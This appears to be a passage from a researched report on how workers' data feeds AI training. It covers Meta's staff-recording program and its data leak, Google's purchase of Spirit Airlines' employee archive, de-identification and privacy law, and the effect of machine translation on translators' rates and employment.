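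- **Rubrics.** Copyright can cover the wording of a lawyer's rubric. It doesn't cover the idea of taking off four points for an invented clause, so another developer can write the same criteria in different words.

Copyright does protect some expert estimates. In 1994 a US appeals court protected a guide to used-car prices because its figures were the editors' own predictions, not facts they had looked up. In 2007 the same court refused to protect a commodities exchange's daily settlement prices, in part because protecting the numbers would have meant protecting the idea of the price itself. A quality score based on an annotator's own weighing of errors is arguably closer to the car guide. But a score that follows a fixed formula, as in MQM, leaves less room for personal judgment, and commissioned annotators have usually signed their rights away in any case.

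In Ross, the editors' links between headnotes and passages helped determine which answers LegalEase graded "great", and Ross used those grades to train its search engine to recognise good answers. But the ruling on infringement concerned the wording of the headnotes. If LegalEase had written every question in its own words and used the links only as a guide, Ross would have had a much better defence, though Thomson Reuters could still have relied on its contract terms.

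### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Contracts and trade-secret law can protect material that copyright doesn't. ITI and CIOL note that a contract's confidentiality terms may forbid a use of a translation that copyright law would allow. If a client's contract bars an agency from using the client's documents for anything except the job, the agency can't lawfully train a shared engine on them, whether or not the sentences are original.

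In the EU and the US, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It can be a single term, a set of ratings, a rubric or a whole method of working. SAP's dictionary of preferred terms would qualify if SAP kept it private, and so would an unpublished translation memory or a rubric that a developer shows only to its contractors. Competitors may still work out the same information independently or from published texts, and translators who change clients may keep using their general skills. Once a client publishes a translation, its wording is no longer secret.

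These rules mostly help whoever controls the information, usually the client, the agency or the developer. A freelancer can have trade secrets too, such as a specialist glossary compiled over many years, but would need to keep them separate from clients' material and share them only under written conditions. Uploading the glossary to an agency's platform without such conditions could end the protection.

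Experts hired by Mercor or Handshake often owe a former employer a duty of confidentiality. That duty gives them a legal reason to refuse when a recruiter asks for old files, and they may be liable if they hand them over. It doesn't prevent them from writing a new rubric based on general professional experience, so a bank can protect its spreadsheets far better than it can keep former analysts from teaching an AI system how to value a company.

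## Employees' messages and keystrokes as training data

Employees usually have even less control over their work than freelancers, because the employer owns what they write on the job as well as the computers and accounts they use. In 2026 Meta recorded its staff at their computers to train AI, and the bankrupt US carrier Spirit Airlines sold its archive of office records to Google for the same purpose. Neither company asked its employees first, but in both cases the employees protested together and won some changes.

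### Meta records its own staff

In an internal memo on 21 April, Meta announced software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). According to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, the software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to build AI agents that could do office tasks by themselves, but its models were still poor at using features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

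A recording of this kind pairs what is on the screen with what the person does next, so a developer can train a model to predict the action, much as supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict a translator's next word. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also described a future in which agents do most of the work and "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Each intervention would then pair the agent's attempt with a human correction, as a post-edit does.

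Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". The tool could also record Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. Meta promised to use the data only to train models, not to judge performance. But the same week it confirmed plans to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, so employees had good reason to be careful about objecting.

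Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the project at a staff meeting on 30 April. He said that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire instead. Common Dreams reports that he assured staff that no human was watching what they did. Zuckerberg may be right that employees provide better data, but that doesn't explain why Meta couldn't ask for volunteers. Meta also owned 49% of Scale AI, which specializes in commissioning data from paid workers, so it had another way to get at least some of the data it needed.

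Meta installed the software only on US-based employees' computers. Carolan (2026), in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, writes that EU privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance, and Platformer gives the same reason for Meta leaving out Europe. Meta also left out staff in the rest of the world, so European law is probably not the whole explanation.

The project also affected employees abroad. In late May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that MCI was drawing on more than 200 apps and websites. According to an internal Meta document, the tool would capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff from any country. Meta's spokesperson said the company had notified employees outside the US that colleagues they wrote to might have the software. People at other companies who wrote to Meta presumably got no such notice.

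One employee examined the tool's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude and found that MCI also had access to code changes, web addresses and copied text, which it stored unencrypted. The employee thought this was enough for "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them, and the post later disappeared. Other employees had replicated the analysis.

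In May more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against MCI, warning among other things that the data could leak. Meta made its first concessions in a memo on 2 June, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption, but they still needed the company's approval to opt out altogether.

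The petitioners were soon proved right about the leak. Meta discovered on 18 June that a security flaw had opened the collected data to its whole workforce, and its first fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Suspends Internal AI Training Programme Amid Privacy Breach*. According to a security notice on 22 June, 45,000 database tables were exposed. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that they included private conversations and performance data. Bosworth admitted that the project had not met the standards in its own privacy review. Meta found no sign that employees had accessed the data improperly, but it paused the project while it investigated, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

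In September the project was still suspended, though Meta had not cancelled it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition by then, and that Meta indicated participation would be optional if MCI returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data, so employees can't tell whether the two months of recordings have already had an effect.

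### Google buys Spirit's archive

Spirit stopped flying in May 2026, and its administrators began selling what was left to pay creditors. In August, members and staff of the Association of Flight Attendants discovered that a plan to auction the company's internal records was "buried" in a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. Google won the auction on 14 August with a $10 million bid. Hong (2026), in *'Adding insult to injury'*, reports that the recruiting firm Mercor had offered $7.5 million.

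The archive contained roughly 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, the company's chat system. The sale price came to less than about 1.7 cents a message, because it also covered spreadsheets, calendars and about 30 million lines of code. Google told Hong that such a dataset could help improve its products and AI models.

The sale left out Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The employees had much less protection. *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) lists payroll records, tax forms and time cards among the assets, with some employee data going back to 1986. The union complained to the court that the privacy terms were written for consumers, although most of the sensitive material concerned employees.

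The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendants' data, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit's Data to Google*. But it did not try to stop the auction or prevent Spirit's creditors from profiting from the archive. "The flight attendants' interest is in confidentiality", the union wrote in its filing. Its president, Sara Nelson, said members were still waiting for accrued vacation and sick pay.

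The objection delayed the sale. On 1 October EPIC, a US privacy group, and Professor Seema Patel filed a brief supporting the union, and 121 federal lawmakers criticized the deal. By mid-October Spirit had agreed to exclude medical data, disability data, and drug and alcohol tests, while talks about the rest continued.

The union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Google had also agreed to leave out safety and disciplinary records and identification documents, Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, would review the de-identified data. Other unions dropped their objections too, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November.

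Google had promised some protection from the start. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out that Google is buying tons of Spirit employee data* (2026) describes Google's promise never to re-identify anyone intentionally and a plan for a court-appointed ombudsman to oversee the removal of identifying information. The union's main achievements were therefore the explicit exclusions and a say in who checks the removal.

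### What de-identification removes and what it leaves

De-identification removes or replaces details that reveal who a person is, such as names, addresses and staff numbers. It does not remove what that person knows about the job. For example, a crew scheduler might write, "Maria, Dan's crew runs out of duty hours at nine, so give the Bogotá flight to the reserve crew and book their hotel before you call them." If software replaces "Maria" and "Dan" with codes, a reader can still learn from the message when to replace a crew, whom to use and in what order to make the arrangements.

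Google says it has "no interest" in receiving anyone's personal information. This is believable, because a model learning to schedule crews gains almost nothing from knowing the names of the people in the messages. Smalley reports that experts expect the messages to help train agents for professional tasks. A carefully de-identified archive may be nearly as good for that purpose as the original.

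Privacy and usefulness conflict more over the links between messages. The union worried that the process would preserve "referential integrity", meaning that each person would get the same code wherever they appear. The same codes that help a model follow a task involving five people over three weeks also let someone collect everything one person wrote and work out who they are.

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Suppose an airline has employed 10,000 people, spread evenly over 10 bases, 20 jobs and 20 starting years. There are 4,000 combinations of base, job and year, so each fits only 2.5 people on average. If one of Maria's messages also mentions a wedding in June, a former colleague could probably identify her. Giving her a new code in every conversation would make this harder, but then the model couldn't connect the parts of a longer task that runs across several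 conversations.

Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, who both work for EPIC, add that AI systems can infer personal attributes by combining such records with public information. They also argue that neither the union nor the employees could enforce Google's promise under contract law. They wrote this before the union won the independent review, which should catch careless de-identification. But a review can't prevent somebody from combining a leaked copy with other sources years later. Meta had completed a privacy review and still lost control of its records.

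De-identification also makes it harder to withdraw. Meta told staff that it would separate MCI data from their identities, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. Translation memories that no longer carry translators' names pose a similar problem.

### Workplace privacy law in the US and Europe

The Yale law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told Reuters that the US has no federal limit on monitoring workers and that state laws at most require employers to inform them. Federal labour law does, however, restrict spying on union organizing. It also generally protects employees who protest together about working conditions, even if they have no union. This gave Meta's petitioners some protection, but not a right to refuse the recording.

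Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji write that most US privacy laws exclude workers. California is the main exception. Since 2023, its consumer privacy act has let employees of large companies ask to see or delete their personal data, with various exceptions. These rights do not cover properly de-identified data. For data to qualify as de-identified, a company must promise not to re-identify it and must bind later recipients by contract, which is very close to what Google promised.

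Bankruptcy law helps explain why Spirit's passengers had better protection than its staff. US law has special safeguards for selling personal information in a bankruptcy, but they cover only information that people gave a company to obtain its products or services. That includes a passenger's booking but not an employee's chat messages, so the flight attendants had to negotiate for protection that the law already offered customers.

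In the EU, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and employees' consent is a weak one. The EU's data protection authorities consider it unlikely that employees can refuse freely, because they may fear the consequences. An employer can instead rely on its legitimate interests, but must weigh them against the employees' rights and respect limits on reusing data for a new purpose. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that feeding a work chat into an AI model is incompatible with the purpose the employer collected it for.

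This was a problem for Meta even though it recorded only US computers, because the recordings still included messages from European employees. Meta told the Irish regulator that collecting EU employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". Lawyers disagree about whether such incidental capture breaks the rules.

Employees in some European countries can also bargain before the recording starts. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A works council could reject a system like MCI, or accept it in return for limits on its use. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected serious crime.

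Even the European rules mostly concern privacy rather than the value of the work. Carolan notes that EU data protection law and the AI Act do not address employees who supply data for models that may make their jobs redundant. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that privacy was a "woefully insufficient" basis for workplace rules because Meta wanted the pooled labour of its workers. In December 2025 the Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals on managing workers by algorithm. The proposals would restrict automated hiring and firing and give workers more say over these systems, but would not give employees a share of the money made from models trained on their data.

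### What collective pressure changed

Both groups of employees started with little that amounted to consent, and their protests improved some of its four elements much more than others.

| Element of consent | Meta in April | Meta by September | Spirit in August | Spirit in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Staff received a memo | Staff knew more, partly from their own analysis | The union found the plan in a filing | The unions had negotiated the terms |
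| Freedom to refuse | None | Recording suspended, and optional if it returns | None | None for individuals, but some categories excluded |
| Specific purpose | Training models | No change | Improving Google's products and AI models | No change, but stricter de-identification |
| Withdrawal | No deletion for individuals | No reported deletion | None | None reported |

It is hard to say how much the petition at Meta achieved by itself. Before the leak, it had won only short pauses and exemptions on request. The leak stopped the project, probably partly because employees had predicted a leak and were ready to complain. Meta could restart MCI whenever it chose, since its promise to make MCI optional is not contractual.

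The flight attendants could not strike because the company had already closed, and their old messages were already in the archive. But Google needed a judge's approval, so the union could delay the sale and draw attention to it by objecting in court. The agreed protections are also more secure than Meta's promise, because they were part of what the judge approved. Former employees who opposed AI training altogether still could not keep their de-identified messages out of it.

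None of the reported concessions gave employees any money for the training data. Even all of Google's $10 million would come to only about $57 for each of the roughly 175,000 employee records in the sale, so a share would not have made much difference to anyone's income. But paying one would have recognized that the employees' know-how had a value apart from the privacy risk. Ajunwa uses the term "captured capital" for data that workers give up involuntarily or under coercion and that firms use to automate work.

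The argument that wages already cover such uses is stronger for a well-paid Meta programmer whose job is to build models than for an airline scheduler in 2015, who could hardly have known that a technology company would train models on their messages. Spirit's employees have already lost their jobs there, so the schedulers and office staff most likely to compete with the resulting agents work at other companies. Nobody in the negotiations represented them as potential competitors, and removing names from the archive doesn't help them.

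### The wider trade in work files

Other companies also want this kind of material, as OpenAI's and Handshake's requests for existing work files showed. Mercor's losing bid means at least two buyers were willing to pay millions for Spirit's archive. WIRED's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* calls the demand a "gold rush" and reports that virtually all the data companies claim that no personally identifiable information goes into AI models. But there is no reliable figure for how many archives have been sold, and Smalley describes the Spirit sale as the first of its scale in the AI era.

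Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji warn that such sales will encourage employers to collect as much data about their staff as possible in case they can sell it later. A price of less than two cents a message seems a weak reason for a healthy company to start recording more. The chance of a sale is a much better reason to keep old messages that the company would otherwise delete, because storage is cheap.

Healthy companies also have trade secrets and client contracts to protect, so failed companies may supply more of these archives. Spirit's bankruptcy filings were public and a judge had to approve the sale, but if a company still in business sells its archive by private contract, its US employees may never find out.

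## What has happened to translators' pay and employment

It will take years to find out whether Spirit's emails help automate the work of schedulers and office staff at other companies. The record for translators is longer, because agencies were using old translations to lower the price of new ones long before machines could translate well. On most measures, translators' pay and employment have got worse, and machine translation is probably a large part of the reason. There is much less evidence that any one translator's own data made a difference.

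### How agencies price a job

Agencies usually pay translators by the word, or by the character in Chinese. Before offering a job, an agency runs the document through its translation memory and sorts the segments by how closely they match earlier ones. A discount grid then sets what percentage of the full rate the agency pays for each group. Agencies commonly treat segments that match by less than about 75% as new text.

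In a hypothetical localization job, a client needs 10,000 words translated at a full rate of €0.10 a word. The last column shows what happens if the agency also machine-translates the new text and pays for post-editing instead.

| Type of text | Words | Share of the full rate | Pay with translation memory | Pay with post-editing too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 2,000 | 25% | €50 | €50 |
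| Fuzzy matches | 3,000 | 60% | €180 | €180 |
| New text | 5,000 | 100%, or 60% for post-editing | €500 | €300 |
| Total | 10,000 | | €730 | €530 |

Without any discounts the job would pay €1,000. The translation memory takes away €270 and machine translation another €200.

Real grids usually divide fuzzy matches into several bands, with lower pay for closer matches, and some pay nothing for repeated text. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese business site's article based on interviews with four translators, reports that agencies in China have started deducting repeated characters from the count. They have also cut their rates several times since 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan per 1,000 characters each time. Ordinary work now pays 150 to 200 yuan per 1,000 characters, with the lowest offers at 30 or 40, compared with 350 to 500 yuan in 2017. The 2017 figure was for high-end work, so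 the comparison probably overstates the fall.

Agencies have a reasonable case for some discount, since a stored sentence saves typing and the client has already paid for it once. Yamada sees the same discounts as a way to continuously hold down translators' pay. Whether a discount is fair depends largely on how much work remains. In software, "Open" may be a command on one screen and a shop's status on another, which in French are "Ouvrir" and "Ouvert" respectively. The translation memory offers an exact match in both cases, so someone still has to check that it is the right one.

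### Whether post-editing saves enough time

Post-editing rates vary widely. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) reports that a large subtitling agency paid translators in Czech translator Petr Čermoch's field $5 per minute of video for translation, then cut this to $1.50 for post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts between Spanish, English and Estonian said agencies had cut word rates by about half, which matches the offer Mac Eoghain turned down for Irish.

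A lower rate does not reduce hourly pay if the work gets faster to the same degree:

new hourly pay / old hourly pay = (share of the old rate) / (share of the old time)

| Time saved by post-editing | Rate cut by 40% | Rate cut by 50% | Rate cut by 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −40% | −50% | −70% |
| 20% | −25% | −38% | −63% |
| 43% | +5% | −12% | −47% |
| 70% | +100% | +67% | 0% |

The 43% comes from a 2010 test by Plitt and Masselot at the software company Autodesk, where the time saved differed widely between translators. In a 2019 test on financial texts by Läubli and colleagues, machine translation made translators into French about 60% faster, but translators into Italian only about 9% faster. A 40% rate cut is therefore close to the share of time translators saved in the better cases, but a 50% cut is more than they saved, and the subtitling agency's 70% cut is far more. Machine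 translation has improved since these tests, so the savings may be bigger now, at least for ordinary text.

The translators who spoke to the Financial Times did not feel that they were saving time. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese in Taiwan, said a thorough check means reading the source and the machine's version simultaneously, which he called two or three times harder than translating. This is one person's estimate and describes effort more than hours, but it points to a weakness in the tests, which measured how fast people can work for a few days, not how long they can keep up that speed. Low pay rates also reward post-editors for checking less, so some of the speed may come from letting more errors through.

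A freelancer's income depends on hours worked as well as hourly pay. Someone who saves 43% of their time needs about 75% more words to fill the same week. If the agency has no extra work to offer, the translator's annual income falls by the full amount of the cut in the per-word rate, whatever happens to hourly pay. The Financial Times has heard that more companies are satisfied enough with machine translation to drop post-editing as well.

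### Work in small, monitored pieces

The rate cuts came with a change in how agencies organize the work. Yamada borrows the term "digital Taylorism" from Joss Moorkens, a translation scholar in Dublin. It refers to Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who advised factories around 1900 to divide skilled jobs into small tasks, then time and standardize each one. In translation, software divides a document into segments, and a platform can distribute them among several freelancers. They work in the platform's editor, which can record how long they take and what they change.

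*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), which Moorkens co-wrote, describes companies trying to automate job allocation, project management and evaluation on such platforms. Translators then have to meet the requirements of the job-allocation software, which Moorkens calls "algorithmic norms", as well as the needs of the reader. The platforms also collect more and more data for improving automation, so the monitoring that puts pressure on translators' pay produces training material as a by-product.

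This arrangement works badly for some kinds of translation. For *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026, recruiting them through their own contacts and social media. Seven described reading a text through before starting, to learn its terms, its tone or, as some put it, its "feel", which a freelancer can't do with 400 words from the middle of a manual.

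The Financial Times compares translators with software developers. AI took over typing out code, which left experienced developers more time for planning and judgment. In translation, it took over deciding how to convey meaning and left translators to check the output. Čermoch said the job "loses all the parts that I love about it". Pay surveys and employment figures don't measure this loss.

### What the US job figures show

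*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) is the most careful study of translators' employment. It compares 695 local labour markets in the United States, where people in some places took up Google Translate much faster than in others after it became a phone app in 2010. Translators' employment did worse where people used the app more, as would be expected if machine translation replaces translators.

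A correlation of this kind could have another cause. For example, a town with a growing immigrant population might use Google Translate more and also hire more interpreters, which would hide part of the effect. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but should affect translators' jobs in no other way. The result held up under this method and under placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should make no difference.

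In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that the United States added roughly 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have. These are mostly jobs that were never created, not dismissals. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, was more positive in 2023, writing that the number of US language professionals had almost tripled in 20 years and that machine translation had not replaced them between 2015 and 2019. The two findings are compatible because employment can grow even if it grows much more slowly than it otherwise would have.

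According to a Financial Times analysis of US data, the number of translators and interpreters has fallen markedly in the past five years, and their share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak. Their typical pay began to fall relative to the average around 2010 and is now consistently below it for the first time. The data cover only employees. Freelancers have probably lost more, because they have no notice period or fixed hours.

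Official figures elsewhere are less complete. *Europe's Language Services in Decline* (Volkova, 2025) reports falling revenue and employment across the European sector, and names stronger competition as a cause alongside AI. Canada's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. In China, output fell in 2025, but the number of people working in translation rose 0.9% from a year earlier to about 6.87 million, according to the industry's 2026 report, cited in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). The Chinese output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, and the headcount does not measure how much paid work each person has.

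The EU institutions are an exception. *The focus is finding people from Ireland* (The Irish Times, October 2026) reported that they were looking for new English translators and expected to struggle to find them, because few Irish pupils study two foreign languages. Since Brexit, Ireland has been the obvious place to look for EU citizens whose first language is English. A large employer with one of the world's best translation archives therefore still wants human translators. This is weak evidence of growing demand, because a translation service also has to replace staff who retire.

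### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Online freelance marketplaces reflect changes sooner than official statistics do. The Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, which tracks the big platforms, recorded almost 50% fewer new translation projects two years after ChatGPT's launch.

*AI and Jobs* (2023) measures what this did to individual freelancers. The study compares translators with people who do construction design on the same kind of platform, on the assumption that ChatGPT could do little of the designers' work. It matches the two groups on their earlier records, which leaves 2,276 workers, and then uses a method called difference-in-differences:

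effect = (change for translators) − (change for designers)

The changes are in the logarithm of earnings, so subtracting them compares the changes in percentage terms. For example, if translators' earnings had dropped by 35% and designers' by 7.5%, translators would have earned 0.65 / 0.925, or about 70%, of what they would have earned if their earnings had changed as designers' did. The actual estimate was −0.353, which is a loss of 29.7% (1 − e^(−0.353)). Translators also accepted fewer translation jobs.

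The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a general slump in online work. It can't remove the effect of another shock that hit only translation, but it is hard to think of one in those months. The estimate covers only earnings from translation, so a freelancer who switched to other work lost less overall. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) therefore analyses freelancers who moved into programming separately from the rest. The study also covers only the early months of ChatGPT, when its translations were much worse than those of today's models, so the loss has probably grown since.

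*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), citing the platform studies, reports that translators' earnings fell without a significant change in prices. Web developers' average earnings rose over the same period. Translators on the platforms therefore mostly lost jobs and kept their rates, whereas translators who work for agencies describe lower rates for the same volume. This difference is plausible because a client on a platform can paste the text into a chatbot, while an agency still needs someone to sign off on the result.

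### What translators report

Association surveys collect information missing from other statistics, such as whether translators plan to leave the profession. Their main weakness is that the translators who respond may not be representative. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, produced the most quoted figures. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) is the largest regular survey in Europe, and *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports one of the newest.

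| Survey | How people came to answer | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | Members chose to reply | 787, including writers and illustrators | 36% of translators had lost work to generative AI, and over 40% had lost income |
| ELIS Research, 2025 | Open online survey, run with industry associations | 1,322, of whom 654 were independent professionals | Almost one in four independents were considering giving up freelancing |
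| Bowker and Rodrigues, November–December 2025 | Invitation to all 2,750 or so members of Quebec's translators' association | 175 complete answers, plus partial ones | 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI |

Angry or worried people have more reason to spend 40 minutes on a questionnaire. In Quebec, 197 people answered the question about leaving, so the 29.4% represents about 58 translators, or 2% of the association. The true share among all members is surely higher than 2%, but it could be well below 29.4%. On the other hand, people who had already left the profession would not appear in the survey, which would make the figure too low. ELIS Research warns that its survey answers are opinions influenced by the general mood of the market, and that most respondents are small firms and freelancers. Nearly a quarter of its independent respondents were in France.

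The surveys are better evidence of how the work has changed, because answers about that depend less on mood. Both agencies and freelancers told ELIS Research that they use machine translation in more than half of their translation work. In a British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues discuss, post-editing made up 23.5% of translators' work on average, but more than half for close to one in five. Those who did more post-editing thought their pay was less fair. Two thirds still expected to remain translators for at least five years.

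In Quebec, 44% of respondents had mixed feelings about AI, over a quarter were positive, and just over 20% were negative. For the first time, though, the companies in the ELIS survey expected the whole global industry to shrink, and three out of four considered the change structural.

### Who gains and who loses

Clients gain most clearly, since they get translations faster and for less money. Readers get some texts that would otherwise not exist in their language, but they lose out when a cheap version replaces a good one. Frey expects the largest benefits in places like Nairobi and Dhaka, where small firms can now bid for foreign contracts in a language they don't write well. But the Financial Times notes that freelancers in poorer countries did well from online translation jobs in the 2010s and are now losing them.

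ELIS Research cites outside research that found big international translation agencies are suffering less than the small firms that fill in its survey. Freelancers complain more often about large agencies, which they see as quicker to use machine translation to cut costs even when the output is poor.

How much competition translators face depends a good deal on their languages. Bowker and Rodrigues point out that AI works relatively well between English and French, which exposes nearly all their respondents to competition from it. Over half of those respondents also described themselves as generalists. A translator into Irish has fewer competitors, whether people or AI, as Mac Eoghain's refusal showed.

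Specialists have generally fared better. One of the Chinese interviewees, Anna, reorganized her translation company around medicine and now charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan a day for interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Her company's annual revenue has recovered to 600,000 or 700,000 yuan after halving during the pandemic. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* also finds healthy employment in technical roles around translation, and a continuing need for excellent translators at the expensive end of the market. The expensive end is too small to help everyone, however.

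Subtitling is among the fields that agencies have squeezed hardest. Interpreting appears to be doing better, and ELIS Research reports that companies in voice services are thriving. But in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that staff at LanguageLine Solutions, a US interpreting company, describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

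Accounts of the effect of seniority differ. The Chinese interviewees say beginners are shut out, because clients want people with years of experience and machines now do the cheap jobs on which beginners used to learn. The Financial Times reports nearly the reverse for post-editing, where experienced translators refuse the work and less skilled people take it. These accounts can both be true, because an experienced translator with direct clients can afford to refuse, while somebody without them takes whatever the agencies still offer. In either case, beginners get less of the work that would teach them the trade.

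### Publishers and AI translation

Two AI translation projects in book publishing probably took little work from translators at first, because most of the books were unlikely to be translated otherwise. In November 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning confirmed a trial of AI translation on fewer than ten commercial novels whose English rights it did not expect to sell. A year later Amazon launched Kindle Translate for self-published authors, few of whom could have paid a translator.

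French translators' groups and the French press reported Harlequin's switch to AI and post-editors in France in December 2025. The publisher stopped working with dozens of translators it had been paying to translate the same kind of romance. Peng Tianyang, who heads a school of translation in Beijing, told an audience at the city's book fair in June 2026 that no reputable publisher would print unedited machine translation. Harlequin's use of post-editors is consistent with that remark. Even if it remains true, a publisher can keep a human in the process and pay for much less human work.

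Experiments with AI translation of books that would otherwise go untranslated could threaten literary translators by making it respectable to use AI for books that humans would have translated. A publisher that is pleased with an AI translation of a minor thriller might next use AI for a book it would have hired a translator for. The known cases are few so far, and most involve genre fiction.

### Does cheaper translation create more work?

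Optimists expect lower prices to increase demand so much that translators end up with as much work as before, or more, and there are good precedents for this. Companies translate far more text today than when translators used typewriters, and the number of US language professionals grew for decades while software made each of them more productive.

The argument needs more than growth in the amount of text, because people now do only part of the work. According to the Chinese industry report, companies deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks entirely by machine and post-edit about 40%. Suppose the rest is ordinary human translation, post-editing pays half the full rate, and all tasks are the same size. The average pay per word is then:

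(0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.5

The volume of text would have to double for translators as a group to earn what they did when people translated everything at the full rate. If the share translated by machine alone rises to 60% and half of the rest is post-edited, the average rate falls to 30% of the full rate, and the volume would have to more than triple.

The volume of translation has risen. The European Commission's machine translation service, eTranslation, handled 891 million pages in 2025, 47 times as many as in its first year. But outside contractors get only about a million pages a year, so machine translation met almost all the new demand. People use free translation for things they would never have paid for, such as a first look at a foreign news article.

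Spending on translation has grown much less. US industry revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, which Frey treats as expansion, but consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years, so revenue fell by around 6% after inflation. Together with the shrinking employment share, this suggests that the optimists were right that demand for translation would grow but, at least since the 2010s, mostly wrong that translators would benefit. They could still be right about translators in fields where mistakes are serious and each additional machine translation needs checking.

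### How much of the loss comes from translators' own data

Other things besides machine translation hurt translators in these years. The Chinese interviewees also blame the pandemic, which stopped in-person events, as well as cutbacks by foreign companies in China and a glut of new translators. Low pay also predates ChatGPT. In 2022, 38% of respondents to a French association's survey were dissatisfied with their situation, mainly because of low rates and too little work. That summer, Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas surveyed 1,966 audiovisual translators across Europe and found persistent insecurity, with large differences between countries.

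These explanations can't account for the results from US cities and freelance platforms, since a pandemic or a slump would also have affected designers and places where people rarely used Google Translate. It seems safe to conclude that machine translation reduced the demand for translators, but how much of the overall decline it caused is far less certain.

The dispute over consent depends on something narrower. Yamada's complaint concerns AI trained on translators' own past work, but none of these studies considers what data the systems learned from. For one translator, the total loss has two parts:

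total loss = (E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂)

- E₀ is what the translator would earn if there were no machine translation.
- E₁ is what they would earn if machine translation had learned from everybody's work except theirs.
- E₂ is what they earn when it has learned from theirs as well.

Only the second part, E₁ − E₂, is due to the translator's own data, so refusing consent could have saved at most that amount. It must be close to zero for a translator who competes with ChatGPT or Google Translate, because one career's output is a tiny fraction of the data such systems learn from. If that translator would have earned €40,000 without machine translation and now earns €28,000, they would still have lost nearly all of the €12,000 if they had refused every request for data.

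The second part can be substantial when a client trains a system on the work of a few people. SAP's model, for instance, chose the right term far more often after training on SAP's post-edits. A post-editor there might reasonably say that their corrections made some later ones unnecessary. If the whole team had refused to let their edits be used, the model would have stayed worse at SAP's terms. SAP could still have used a general model and paid people to fix the terms, so the team would have kept some of the work, but not at the old rate.

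Translation memory is the clearest link between a translator's own data and lower pay, and it involves no AI training. In the invented job at the start, the agency gets the €270 discount only because it has stored earlier translations. If the same freelancer translated the previous version of the manual, those stored sentences are the freelancer's own. The €200 lost to post-editing would disappear only if the agency had no usable machine translation, and one person's refusal can't bring that about. Refusing to hand over the translation memory wouldn't reliably prevent the €270 discount either, because the client can rebuild the memory.

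A refusal by nearly all translators in a language could have had a larger effect, particularly for a small language such as Irish. For translation between English and French, it would have come too late, because developers already had archives and published translations. Better general models would probably still have lowered rates eventually, but perhaps some years later, and a few more years at the old rate would have been worth a lot to translators close to retirement.

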